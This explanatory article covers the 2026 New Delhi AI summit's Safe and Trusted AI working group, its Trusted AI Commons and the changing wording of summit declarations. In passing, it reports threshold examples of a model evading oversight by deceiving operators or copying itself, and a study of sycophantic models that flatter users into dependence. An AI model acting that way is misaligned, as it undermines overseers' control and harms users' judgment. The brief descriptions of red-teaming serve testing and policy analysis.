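# The Safe and Trusted AI working group at the 2026 New Delhi AI summit

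## The summits and the working group

The Safe and Trusted AI working group was one of seven international groups that prepared the India AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026. Its members came from governments and international organisations. The group worked on safety, specifically how a country can tell whether to rely on an AI system and what tools and policies it needs to do so. It produced two voluntary texts: a framework for a shared store of testing tools called the Trusted AI Commons and a guidance note on AI governance.

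The Delhi summit was the fourth in a series. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Britain and South Korea held the second in Seoul in May 2024, and France hosted the third in Paris in February 2025. Governments came to the first two mainly to discuss severe dangers from the most advanced AI models. By the Delhi summit, the first in a developing country, the hosts had shifted the focus to the uses of AI in health, farming, schools and public services. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, treats that shift as deliberate and largely welcomes it.

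### Frontier AI and how people test it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can translate, write code and answer medical questions, while older systems did one job each. A model that was at the frontier during the Bletchley summit is far behind it now. Few companies can afford to build frontier models, and most of those are American or Chinese. Everyone else, including most governments, gets these models only as finished products and has to find out from the outside what they do.

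An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system does, how well, and with what harms. Benchmarks are the most familiar kind. Suppose a health ministry wants to know whether a model gives sound advice about childhood fevers in Tamil. Its benchmark might hold 500 questions in Tamil, each with an answer that doctors have agreed on, and the score would be the share of questions the model gets right. Because every model is tested on the same questions and scored the same way, the ministry can compare two products or check whether an update has made one of them worse. However, the score reflects only what the questions cover, and a model whose developers trained it on those questions will look better than it is.

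In red-teaming, people deliberately try to make the system fail. A nurse might describe symptoms in dialect, leave out the child's age, or insist that a dangerous dose is normal in her clinic. According to Digital Watch's *Driving Social Good with AI*, Mala Kumar of Humane Intelligence, an organisation that runs such exercises, told a Delhi session that red-teaming brings domain experts together to probe a model's failures in a particular context. Red-teamers find failures that nobody thought to put into a benchmark. They learn much less about how often those failures happen in ordinary use, so testers usually want both benchmarks and red-teaming.

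Partnership on AI's *Closing the assurance divide* (2026) counts benchmarking, red-teaming, audits, certificates and risk assessments as AI assurance, which means assessing whether a system is trustworthy and communicating the result. Developers can assess their own systems or have outsiders do it. The difference matters because a developer that tests its own model also chooses the tests and decides which results to publish.

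One government answer to that problem is an AI safety institute, a state-backed body that tests AI models and develops methods for testing them. It gives a government its own engineers to examine a model, so the government need not rely on the company's word. The British and American institutes, the first two major ones, never had the legal power to stop a release and worked with the access companies chose to give them.

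### Bletchley and Seoul

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. The list printed by Computer Weekly includes the United States and China, as well as India, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, so the participants were not all rich countries. The signatories wrote that frontier models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm if people misuse them, or if developers cannot control them or make them behave as intended. They named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern, and disinformation as a risk that frontier models could amplify. They were concerned partly because nobody fully understands what these models can do, which makes their abilities hard to predict. Commentators often call this an agenda of existential risk, as do Singh and colleagues, but the declaration itself uses the word "catastrophic".

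The opening passages of the Bletchley Declaration also address bias, privacy, transparency and help for developing countries. Most of the practical programme, however, grew out of the later part on frontier models. Governments were to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and write policies in proportion to them. The policy work included better evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing and more technical skill in the public sector.

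The most concrete promise at Bletchley concerned testing. Singh and colleagues recount that countries and companies agreed to state-led testing of next-generation models before deployment, partly through the new safety institutes. The agreement was set out separately from the declaration, in a statement by the British chair that fewer governments joined. Until then, developers alone had decided whether their models were safe enough to release. Now a government body was expected to examine the models first, though there was no penalty for skipping this step. Britain, the United States, Singapore and the EU later set up institutes or equivalent offices. The Bletchley governments also commissioned a scientific report on AI risks under the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

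Three groups signed three different texts in Seoul, and India's position depends on the text. Leaders signed the first, the Seoul Declaration, on 21 May 2024. They represented Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the EU. They called for more safety institutes and an international network to connect them. Singh and colleagues count India among the notable absentees, along with China, Brazil, South Africa and Russia.

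India did sign the second text, the ministerial statement of 22 May, which 27 countries and the EU endorsed and China did not. Its central idea is the threshold, a level of danger that people define in advance so that they can recognise when a model reaches it. The ministers undertook to identify the points at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe without precautions. Their examples were a model that gives real help to a non-state group seeking chemical or biological weapons, and one that evades human oversight, for instance by deceiving its operators or copying itself without permission. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contains none, and governments have not agreed on common thresholds at any summit since. Still, India had endorsed the central idea of frontier safety less than two years before it hosted a summit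 that, by common report, set the subject aside.

Companies signed the third text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. There were sixteen of them at the summit, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the French firm Mistral, China's Zhipu AI and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. None was Indian. Each company promised to go through a sequence of steps:

1. It assesses the risks of a frontier model before release and, where appropriate, before and during training.
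2. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and it monitors how close its models come to them.
3. It writes down which safeguards will keep a model below the thresholds.
4. It decides beforehand what it will do if a model reaches a threshold anyway. In the extreme case, where no safeguard is enough, it does not develop or deploy the model at all.

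The companies also agreed to keep improving their methods, assign responsibility inside the firm, publish how they carry out the commitments, and explain what part governments and other outsiders play in the assessments. They could hold back details that would raise the risk or give away sensitive commercial information. Each was to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit.

The weakness is that the company sets the threshold, measures its own model against it, and reports the result. A published threshold is still more useful than a general promise to be responsible, because an outsider can later compare it with what the company did.

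### Paris, and the institutes under new names

The agenda widened at the Paris summit. HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* lists the priorities of the closing statement, which include access to AI for countries that lack it, avoiding concentrated markets, the future of work, and AI that is sustainable for people and the planet. The statement also includes "safe, secure and trustworthy" in a longer list of adjectives. India co-chaired the summit, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report*, so the turn toward development that people associate with Delhi had Indian backing a year earlier.

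The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris summit statement, for different reasons. British officials found it unclear on global governance and thought it didn't address national security enough. The American vice-president, J. D. Vance, used his summit speech to argue for opportunity over caution and against heavy European regulation. Within days the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June 2025 the American government turned its own institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, the national standards agency.

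Singh and colleagues say the institutes' scope has broadened as a result. The institutes now take part in standard-setting and test models for national security risks such as cyber and biological attacks, whereas earlier they also dealt with bias and freedom of speech. On bias, though, their scope seems to have narrowed. The British institute dropped the subject from its priorities in the same year that India's organisers were adding it to theirs.

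The network that leaders had called for in Seoul first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were the EU and nine countries, including Kenya but not India. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. By the time delegates reached Delhi, the two best-known institutes and their network had all dropped "safety" from their names without India needing to persuade them.

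### The working group

The Indian organisers divided their summit into three themes, called sutras, and seven working groups, called chakras. According to the Carnegie Endowment, India chaired every group alongside foreign co-chairs. Besides the Safe and Trusted AI group, there were groups on skills and jobs, inclusion, energy and resilience, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth and social good.

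IndiaAI, the government body that runs the national AI programme, set out the mandate of Safe and Trusted AI in a background note before the summit, under the motto "Technology-Led Governance for All". IndiaAI argued that governments have mostly tried to govern AI through policy documents and compliance rules, but that systems of this scale also need technical safeguards. Auditing systems, automated bias detection, privacy-enhancing technologies, and machine unlearning (which removes the influence of particular data from a model after training) already exist, but few countries outside the richest have access to them. IndiaAI warned that if this continues, only technologically advanced regions will be able to oversee AI. It proposed spreading the tools, and was openly wary of the alternative, regulation that "may stifle innovation".

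This mandate includes testing before release, as the Bletchley summit did, but for a different purpose. At Bletchley, a few governments wanted to examine a few very powerful models before their makers released them. IndiaAI wanted every country to be able to test any system its hospitals or ministries were about to adopt. The mandate sets no thresholds and does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

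Balaraman Ravindran chaired the group. He heads the Department of Data Science and AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, in Chennai, and its Centre for Responsible AI. He had led the committee that drafted India's AI governance guidelines and had worked on the scientific report that came out of Bletchley, so he knew the frontier agenda firsthand. The co-chairs were Ambassador Garcia of Brazil and Yoichi Iida of Japan.

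The fullest account of the group's work comes from Ravindran, in a June 2026 podcast interview, Singh and Ravindran's *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?*. He recalled no disagreement with his co-chairs about what the two texts should focus on, only discussions about mechanisms and wording. This was probably because, as he also said, all three believed from the first day that regulation should not stand in the way of adoption. His account is a chair's recollection of his own success, and it is better evidence that the chairs were like-minded than of what the other members thought.

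Ravindran said the group included only country representatives and international organisations, not companies. But he also said that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and NVIDIA all supported the idea of the Commons when the group suggested it. Companies also had a prominent place in the public part of the group's main preparatory event.

That event took place in Chennai on 10 and 11 December 2025. Press Information Bureau's *IIT Madras and IndiaAI Mission to Host Global Conclave* (2025), the government's announcement, describes a formal opening on the first evening, then a full day of public sessions alongside a closed meeting of the working group, which members could also join online. According to the programme, CeRAI's *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI*, about twenty participants discussed governance guidelines in a closed morning session while a public panel debated a shared repository for safety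 resources. In the afternoon, the closed session took up the repository and the public panel took up the guidelines. The organisers had listed speakers from Microsoft, Anthropic, Infosys and Wipro, from the British AI Security Institute, and from the Frontier Model Forum, a body of leading AI developers. Peter Mattson, founder of MLCommons, an industry-backed organisation that maintains benchmarks, gave the keynote on the repository.

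The two outputs had already been proposed ten weeks before the summit, though the repository was still called "AI Safety Commons". IIT Madras (2025) quotes Mohammad Safirulla, a director of the IndiaAI Mission, who expected the Chennai discussions to feed into the leaders' declaration. He also said that each of the seven working groups drew on experts from 112 countries and international organisations. That figure covers those who could take part, and far fewer governments endorsed the results.

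The Framework for the Trusted AI Commons is a plan for an open repository of tools, benchmarks and best practices for testing AI, intended especially for countries with limited means. The Guidance Note on AI Governance is a voluntary list of issues that a national AI policy should address, and 22 countries endorsed it.

The Delhi declaration, the summit's non-binding closing statement of 21 February 2026, mentions both the Commons and the guidance note. Under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI" in the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), the participants "recognize the development of" the Commons "as well as its voluntary guidance note". The note is a separate document, although this wording makes it sound like an appendix to the Commons. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has since published a joint text of two heads of government that credits the note to the working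 group. The Indian ministry lists ninety countries as endorsers of the declaration, plus the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. Singh and colleagues' figure of 92 countries seems to count the two organisations twice. The United States, Britain, China and Russia all endorsed the declaration. It has much broader support than any earlier summit achieved, but it requires very little of its endorsers.

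### One name for three things

People use "Safe and Trusted AI" for the working group, for a strand of public sessions at the summit, and for part of India's domestic AI programme. Writers on the summit often confuse the three, and the government has not clearly distinguished them. The Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) describes the working group in one sentence, on governance capacity and shared learning between countries, and then describes Indian projects under the same heading.

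Those projects belong to the IndiaAI Mission, the national programme for computing power, data, skills and AI development. Under the mission's Safe and Trusted AI pillar, the government has selected 13 projects to build tools for safety, bias mitigation, transparency and accountability, and is setting up an Indian safety institute. Other countries in the working group did not negotiate any of this. The link between the mission and the group is Ravindran, who told Singh that the first draft of the group's guidance note borrowed principles from the Indian guidelines his committee had written. He insisted that the group did not copy them, and suggested reading India's guidelines as one example of how a country might turn the note into national policy.

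The sessions were panel discussions in which speakers represented themselves or their employers. Some had a practical link to the group. On 17 February the OECD, Mozilla, Mistral, the British AI Security Institute and others held one on open-source tools for testing AI, with Ravindran on the panel, and invited developers worldwide to submit tools that would inform the Commons. Others did not have the group's authority, even when its chair was involved. A Global South research network on AI safety started this way at the summit, and Singh and Ravindran describe it as an "unofficial" result that no country backed. The Indian government, not the working group, drew up the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments for companies, and thirteen signed them.

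Four topics usually come up in writing about Safe and Trusted AI, and they are not equally central to the group's work. The capacity to evaluate AI systems is clearly the group's own subject, since the Commons exists to supply it. Bias is also included. IndiaAI put automated bias detection into the mandate, and CPPR's *India AI Summit*, a commentary from a research centre in Kochi, lists bias-mitigation methods among the resources the framework is meant to gather. In both cases, bias is presented as something countries need tools for. More specific work on bias came from outside the group. For example, Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* reports that the research network presented projects on multilingual benchmarks and gender safety at its launch.

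The mandate clearly leans toward techno-legal governance, which means building legal duties into the technical design of systems. It mentions automated compliance monitoring and technology-enabled safeguards. But the term itself and the detailed version of the idea belong to India's domestic guidelines. Ravindran said that even there it is only one part of the approach, because the technology is not ready to be relied on alone.

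Deepfakes, meaning AI-made images, sound or video that pass for real recordings, have the weakest link to the group. They appear in neither the mandate nor the Delhi declaration, and Ravindran did not mention them when he described the two outputs. The Indian government addresses them in domestic guidelines, which encourage watermarking among other voluntary tools, according to The AI Track's *India AI Governance Guidelines Released Ahead of 2026 Global Summit*. Child safety also has a weak link to the group. IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes* lists a document on AI and child safety beside the framework and the guidance note, but Ravindran named only the framework and the note as his group's work.

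## What trust, safety and security mean

In the working group's name, "safe" describes a system and its effects, while "trusted" describes people's attitude toward the system. The Delhi declaration uses "secure" where the group's name has "safe". Officials often use the three words interchangeably, which makes it hard to tell what a government has endorsed.

### Definitions

Trust is a person's or an institution's willingness to rely on a system. Trustworthiness is the set of properties that would justify relying on it. A nurse who acts on a chatbot's advice about a feverish child trusts the chatbot, whether or not the advice is good. The chatbot is trustworthy if its advice is usually right, if it flags the cases it can't handle, and if someone is accountable for its mistakes. A survey of nurses can measure their trust in the chatbot, but assessing its trustworthiness requires testing it.

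The philosopher Annette Baier's 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust* defines trust more strictly. To trust someone is to accept that they could harm you but expect that they won't, because they bear you some good will. In her example, Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because they had only relied on him. By that standard, the nurse only relies on the chatbot. She trusts the company that built it and the ministry that approved it. Policy documents nearly always use "trust" in the weaker sense of willingness to rely, and it has that meaning here.

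Another philosopher, Onora O'Neill, has argued since her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, that more trust is a poor goal. People should trust what is trustworthy and refuse to trust what isn't, which requires evidence of competence, honesty and reliability. Her argument applies directly to AI policy, because a government can raise trust in a system through advertising without improving the system.

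The 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards agency, describes a trustworthy AI system as valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair, with harmful bias managed. NIST defines a safe system as one that does not, under defined conditions, endanger human life, health, property or the environment. Because safety depends on those conditions, a chatbot that is safe for a trained nurse to use may be unsafe for a parent alone at night.

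People who work on AI disagree about which harms the word "safety" should cover. *AI Governance, Safety and Infrastructure* (Sengupta, 2026), a briefing note written for events around the summit, describes the two main camps. One worries about unlikely but enormous harms, such as humans losing control of very capable systems. The other, which includes many civil society groups and governments of the Global South (developing countries), means harms that people can already observe: discrimination, false information, lost privacy and insecure work. Leaving "safety" out of a text therefore removes a word that both camps use.

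Security, in the engineering sense, is protection against attack and misuse. A secure system keeps its data confidential, stops outsiders from altering it, and stays available when people need it. If someone slips false dosages into the documents that the fever chatbot draws on, its security has failed. Poor security usually makes a system unsafe eventually, but a secure system can also be unsafe. For example, the chatbot might recommend an adult dose for a toddler even though nobody has tampered with anything.

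Officials also use "security" to mean protecting the nation. The British institute that changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name mostly uses the word this way. The toddler's dose would not be a security problem in this sense either.

### "Seen as safe"

Ravindran, the group's chair, gave his own definition when Nidhi Singh asked why the press thought the summit had sidelined safety. He said that "trust is broader than safety", and that AI should be safe and "should also be seen as safe".

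Taken literally, this defines trust as safety plus a reputation for safety. An unsafe system could then never count as trusted, however many people relied on it. In ordinary usage, and in NIST's and O'Neill's, people can and do trust unsafe things. Ravindran was speaking off the cuff in a podcast and probably meant to describe a goal, systems that are safe and that people know to be safe. That goal is reasonable, but the definition hides the most dangerous combination, an unsafe system that people trust, because it doesn't let safety and trust vary independently.

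Suppose a health ministry gives the fever chatbot to every rural clinic. If the chatbot is safe and the nurses trust it, children get better care.

If the chatbot is safe but the nurses distrust it, they leave it switched off and the benefit is lost. This outcome most troubled the summit's hosts, who wanted AI in clinics, schools and government offices. Building trust is the right policy here because the trust would be justified. The ministry can do this honestly by publishing test results, letting nurses try the chatbot on cases they know, and making clear who is responsible for errors.

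If the chatbot is unsafe, the nurses' distrust of it protects the patients. But distrust only helps people who can refuse to use a system. It does not protect a family whose welfare claim is rejected by an algorithm.

In the remaining case, the chatbot is unsafe but the nurses trust it. Children are harmed without the usual signs of failure. Adoption is high, complaints are few, and nurses surveyed report as much confidence as they would if the chatbot were safe. A ministry that judged its policy by how much people trust AI would therefore consider the policy a success. Nurses who trust the chatbot also stop checking its answers, which removes a safeguard.

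A small trial in Pakistan suggests how easily wrong AI advice can mislead doctors. In the trial, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025), 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT that they were free to ignore. Half of the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six cases. Doctors with the unaltered advice scored about 85% on average and those with the altered advice about 73%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. All of them had taken 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The size of the effect is uncertain with only 44 participants, but the errors misled doctors who were better prepared than most clinic staff will be.

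Ravindran is aware of the problem. Asked for a neglected risk, he named people's growing dependence on AI, especially emotional dependence. He described to Singh a study in which people who had been rude to someone were less likely to apologise after discussing the quarrel with an AI model, because the model took their side. His description fits *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, which reported experiments with about 1,600 people. Participants who talked to a flattering model were less willing to repair the relationship and more convinced that they were in the right. The same flattery also made them trust the model more and keener to use it again.

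Sengupta cites 2004 work on automation that treats both overuse and underuse as matters of trust. People who trust a machine too much over-rely on it, while people who trust it too little leave a good one unused. On that account, trust should match what the machine can do, which sometimes means lowering trust.

Sengupta cites a 2025 survey in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, in which 66% of respondents used AI with some regularity but only 46% were willing to trust it. She calls this a paradox. Baier's distinction between reliance and trust makes it less strange, since people rely on many things they don't trust, often because an employer or convenience leaves them little choice. Usage figures are therefore a poor measure of trust. The survey also found more trust in emerging economies (57%) than in advanced ones (39%). If that is right, people in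 the countries the working group most wanted to help already trust AI more than people in rich countries do, but those countries lack the means to check whether the trust is deserved.

### From "safe" to "secure"

The planned repository's name changed from "AI Safety Commons" to "Trusted AI Commons" within about two months. The programme from CeRAI, Ravindran's research centre, still used the first name when the working group met in Chennai on 11 December 2025 under the name "Safe and Trusted AI". The new name appears in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a paper dated 10 February 2026 with which EU officials circulated a revised draft of the declaration to member states. IndiaAI lists the finished document as "Framework for the Trusted AI Commons".

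Singh and colleagues were still using the old name, "AI Safety Commons", at the end of April. The contents seem to have changed less than the name, since CPPR, the research centre in Kochi, describes the final framework as a plan for a repository of "technical AI safety resources".

The working group kept "Safe" in its name throughout, but the declaration doesn't use that name. In the preamble, where the participants list the principles behind the seven groups, this group's principle is "trustworthiness of AI systems". The group's section is headed "Secure and Trusted AI". This is similar to "safe, secure and trustworthy", a stock phrase from earlier summits that appears in both the Seoul and Paris texts, but it omits "safe".

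### The declaration's three sentences

The section on "Secure and Trusted AI", as India's Ministry of External Affairs published it, is three sentences long.

In the first sentence, the participants call "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" the foundation for "building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits". "Robust" means that a system keeps working when conditions are unusual or hostile. The participants soundly put trustworthy systems first and trust second, an order O'Neill would probably accept. But they then treat trust as a step towards benefits, and they give no other reason in this sentence for wanting trustworthy systems, such as preventing harm to people.

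The second sentence opens by noting that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". This closely resembles a line from the first summit. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks and of actions to address them" was "especially urgent". Whoever wrote the Delhi sentence very likely had the older one at hand. The Delhi version changes "risks" to "security aspects" and "especially urgent" to "remains important", and it omits the actions. Unlike "risks", "security aspects" does not imply that anything could go wrong.

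The participants then "recognize the importance" of four things. The first is "security in AI systems", which most plainly means protecting the systems themselves. The second is "industry-led voluntary measures". At Bletchley, governments had written that the developers of unusually powerful models bear a "particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, but the Delhi wording doesn't mention anyone's responsibility. The third is the "adoption of technical solutions", which reflects the working group's mandate to favour tools over rules. The fourth is "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation while promoting the public interest" over a system's whole life. The Bletchley signatories had similarly asked countries to consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach.

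In the last sentence, the participants "recognize the development of" the working group's two outputs. For most of the other groups' outputs, they "take note of" the work, a phrase that implies neither approval nor disapproval. "Recognize" is slightly more favorable, but the adjectives limit any approval it conveys. "Voluntary" occurs three times in the three sentences, once alongside "non-binding".

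The section does not mention any harm or any group that might suffer one. Endorsing it did not require a government to test anything.

### Counting the word

Singh and colleagues report that references to "AI safety" fell from 15 in the Bletchley Declaration to 14 in the Seoul Declaration, 6 in the Paris statement and none in Delhi. These counts are worth checking against the published texts because other writers can easily repeat them.

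The Bletchley figure of 15 is correct if it includes every "safe" and "safety" in the body of the text. The exact phrase "AI safety" occurs only four times. Counting the same words in the body of the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) gives 12. The Seoul total reaches 14 only if the "safe" in the title and the word "safeguards" are added, and counting the title would also raise the Bletchley total to 16. The Paris figure of 6 is correct for the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025). The Delhi figure of zero is correct under any method.

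The table shows the published figures beside a recount of the four texts that excludes their titles. The last column counts "risk" in all its forms.

| Text | Published count | "Safe" and "safety" | "AI safety" | "Risk" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 15 | 15 | 4 | 18 |
| Seoul, 2024 | 14 | 12 | 7 | 4 |
| Paris, 2025 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Delhi, 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The trend across the summits depends on which term is counted. Uses of "AI safety" peaked in Seoul, even though its document was shorter than Bletchley's, but uses of "risk" fell steeply there, well before India's turn to draft. Titles such as "AI Safety Summit" and "Frontier AI Safety Commitments" inflate the totals, accounting for three of the seven uses of "AI safety" in Seoul. In Paris in 2025, leaders used the phrase only in one sentence about the earlier summits, where it appears twice.

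A word count also can't show how to interpret the words that remain. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* quotes the Delhi line on "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" as evidence that safety "still played a part". Singh and colleagues cite the same section as the place where safety gave way to something else. Both readings are possible because NIST's sense of "trustworthy" includes "safe".

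The summit's defenders have their own figure, but it is weaker evidence. Ravindran estimated that more than 60% of the summit's events dealt with "access, safety, cross-border collaboration, and related matters". Carnegie India's written notes to the same interview give the list as safety, trust and cross-border collaboration, with "trust" in place of "access". Because the category is wide enough to include access to AI, the estimate is of little use in judging how much time anyone spent on safety.

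The zeros in the bottom row are the most solid result. If the drafters had just preferred a different vocabulary, some other word for danger would probably appear, but "risk" and "harm" are missing too. The counts don't show who wanted the text written this way, or whether any government's policy changed too.

### Why the word disappeared

One explanation is a general turn toward "security". The dates fit, since the British and American institutes and their international network had all dropped the word "safety" by the end of 2025, and by the Delhi summit it had lost favor with officials who used to promote it. But governments could still use the word. The United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3* records that in July 2026 they held a session of the UN's new dialogue on AI governance under the old title, "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI". There is also no direct evidence that the Delhi drafters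 took their wording from the institutes.

The host's priorities are better documented. Ravindran said that an exclusive focus on safety would have been "a little counterproductive" at a summit in the Global South. Where AI could improve basic health care and schooling, he thought it wrong to open with "a 0.0001 percent existential risk", a rhetorical figure for which he gave no source. CPPR calls the framing an intentional shift away from risk, and Singh and colleagues say that India did not push for safety in the declaration. Other governments probably had similar priorities. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first in the consultations before the UN dialogue, while most other groups put safety first.

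This explains the declaration's emphasis on benefits well, but explains the absence of "safe" less well. The Indian government had no objection to the word, which it had used in the name of the working group and in its domestic programme. In January 2025 it had also announced an IndiaAI Safety Institute. It could have written "safe, secure and trusted" without changing its priorities, so something else probably made the word inconvenient.

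The United States is the obvious candidate, because it had refused to sign in Paris and India wanted to avoid a second refusal. *The Daily Tribune*, a Bahraini newspaper, reports in *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* that the hosts delayed publication to collect more names. It also quotes the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, as saying "We totally reject global governance of AI." The two governments issued a separate joint declaration in favour of AI policy that is "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". According to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains, on the sidelines of the summit.

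The Delhi declaration also omits the word "governance", which occurs five times in the Paris statement. The working group's second output is titled "Guidance Note on AI Governance", but the declaration calls it a "voluntary guidance note". That change is hard to explain as a preference for talking about benefits. It would make sense if the drafters were avoiding a term that the Americans had said they would not accept, and they may have left out "safety" for the same reason.

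All of this evidence is circumstantial, and some facts don't fit it well. The "Secure and Trusted AI" section in the Council of the EU's copy of 10 February matches the published version word for word, so the hosts can't have won any last-minute signatures by softening it, though they may have cleared the wording with Washington earlier. The Commons was renamed, but the United States was still not among the countries endorsing it, according to CPPR. American dislike of the word "safety" may also have been weak. When President Trump and the heads of AI companies signed an agreement involving independent auditors in September 2026, Hindustan Times' *Trump and AI CEOs sign AI safety pact* (2026) used the word in its headline, though the newspaper chose it, so it is little evidence of the White House's attitude.

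American endorsement is still the most likely reason for the specific deletions, and India's own priorities as host explain why it had little reason to resist them. The EU paper describes its draft as "revised", so at least one earlier version existed. If an earlier version included the word "safe", that would largely settle the question.

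## The Trusted AI Commons

The Trusted AI Commons is the working group's most practical idea. A health ministry that can't afford to write its own tests for a chatbot could look there for tests that others have written. The framework is only a plan for the repository, which had not opened four months after the summit.

### The problem it addresses

CPPR describes the framework in more detail than other commentators. It says the drafters begin by noting that countries broadly agree on principles for responsible AI, but that "their translation into practice remains constrained by limited mechanisms for implementation". The drafters also cite unequal access to resources, technical support and capable institutions.

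The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, had already reported in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* that almost every country endorses principles such as fairness and transparency, but that these remain aspirations until someone turns them into benchmarks, testing frameworks and safeguards. For example, a ministry that agrees medical AI should be safe still has to check whether a chatbot gets the paracetamol dose right in Tamil. To do that, it needs test questions, answers that doctors accept, and software to run the test.

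Ravindran told Nidhi Singh that people don't yet understand what safety looks like in the Global South, and that they lack the tools, datasets and benchmarks to test frontier models, or products built on them, for use there. A repository helps with the lack of tools if somebody has already built them. According to Singh and Ravindran, several isolated groups have done so, and the Commons would make their work easier to find.

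The Commons would do much less to help people understand how AI systems fail. If a family shares one phone, a clinic's chatbot might mix up the grandmother's symptoms with the baby's. Nobody will write a test for that failure until someone has seen it happen. A repository also can't supply the engineers to run the tests it lists.

### Commons, federated, modular

A commons is a resource that a group of people share and look after together, such as a pasture or a fishing ground. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the American political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that users had often managed such resources well for generations without a private owner or a government in charge. Where this lasted, the users had clear rules about who could take what, watched one another, and punished those who broke them. According to CPPR, the framework's drafters want countries to treat responsible AI similarly,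 as a resource shared by society rather than a private technology or a regulated product.

The comparison with a pasture is limited, because overgrazing can ruin a pasture but a thousand ministries can copy the same software without using it up. A digital commons more often fails because everyone uses the software and nobody maintains it. The herders and fishers Ostrom studied penalized people who didn't do their share. The Trusted AI Commons has no equivalent penalties, since all participation is voluntary.

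The framework describes the repository as federated, which normally means that it links collections held by different organisations instead of storing everything in one place. A search might bring up a benchmark on a server in Chennai and an audit checklist on one in Brasília. Each organisation would keep control of its own material and could correct or withdraw it. Ravindran, however, told Singh that the idea was to bring everything into "one central repository", and the participants speak of "consolidating" resources in the Delhi declaration. These descriptions are compatible if the central repository is only an index. An index is cheap to run, but its usefulness depends on contributors maintaining their own material, and links can stop working.

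Because the framework is modular, a country can take some parts and leave the rest. It could borrow a benchmark, ignore the audit checklist and keep its own laws. CPPR stresses that the framework doesn't prescribe a regulatory model or call for countries' rules to converge. Nigeria and Singapore could therefore use the same tool under quite different laws. But if each country edits the questions and picks its own pass mark, results may stop being comparable, and a chatbot's pass in one country would be little guide to how it would do in another.

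### What the repository would hold

CPPR lists five kinds of resource, all of which a health ministry might want before it gave a chatbot to its clinics:

- An evaluation tool is software that puts questions to a model, records the answers and scores them. Inspect, which the British AI Security Institute gives away free, is a well-known one.
- A benchmark supplies the questions and the scoring rule.
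- A red-teaming framework gives testers a method for attacking a system, often with a stock of prompts that have already broken other models.
- An auditing instrument is a checklist or template for examining the records behind a system, such as where the training data came from and who handles complaints.
- A bias-mitigation method changes the system itself, for instance by adding training examples in a dialect that it handles badly.

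Unlike the other resources, which find faults, the bias mitigation methods repair them. They will mostly be useful to local developers, because a ministry that buys a finished product usually can't retrain it.

The list may have narrowed during drafting. In December 2025, when the working group met in Chennai, CeRAI described a repository that would "possibly" contain datasets and benchmarks, tools and frameworks, best practices, and governance protocols. Neither CPPR's list nor the declaration's description of the Commons includes governance protocols. They may have moved into the guidance note.

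The summit also produced a Global AI Impact Commons, which is easy to confuse with the Trusted AI Commons. It came from the working group on economic growth and social good and collects examples of AI in use. The participants describe it in their declaration (Embassy of India, Belgrade copy) as a voluntary initiative to help countries adopt and repeat successful uses of AI. Ravindran gave the example of someone who wants to meet a particular goal in a country's schools and searches for an AI system that has met it elsewhere. An official could find a tutoring system in the Impact Commons and a way to test it in the Trusted AI Commons. An official who used only the Impact Commons would mostly see projects that had gone well.

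### Who would run it

The framework provides for a small secretariat hosted by India, an informal steering group that meets twice a year, and networks of volunteers who contribute the material. CPPR does not report who sits on the steering group, who appoints them, or whether they can overrule the secretariat. In practice, the secretariat would probably make most decisions, including what appears on the front page.

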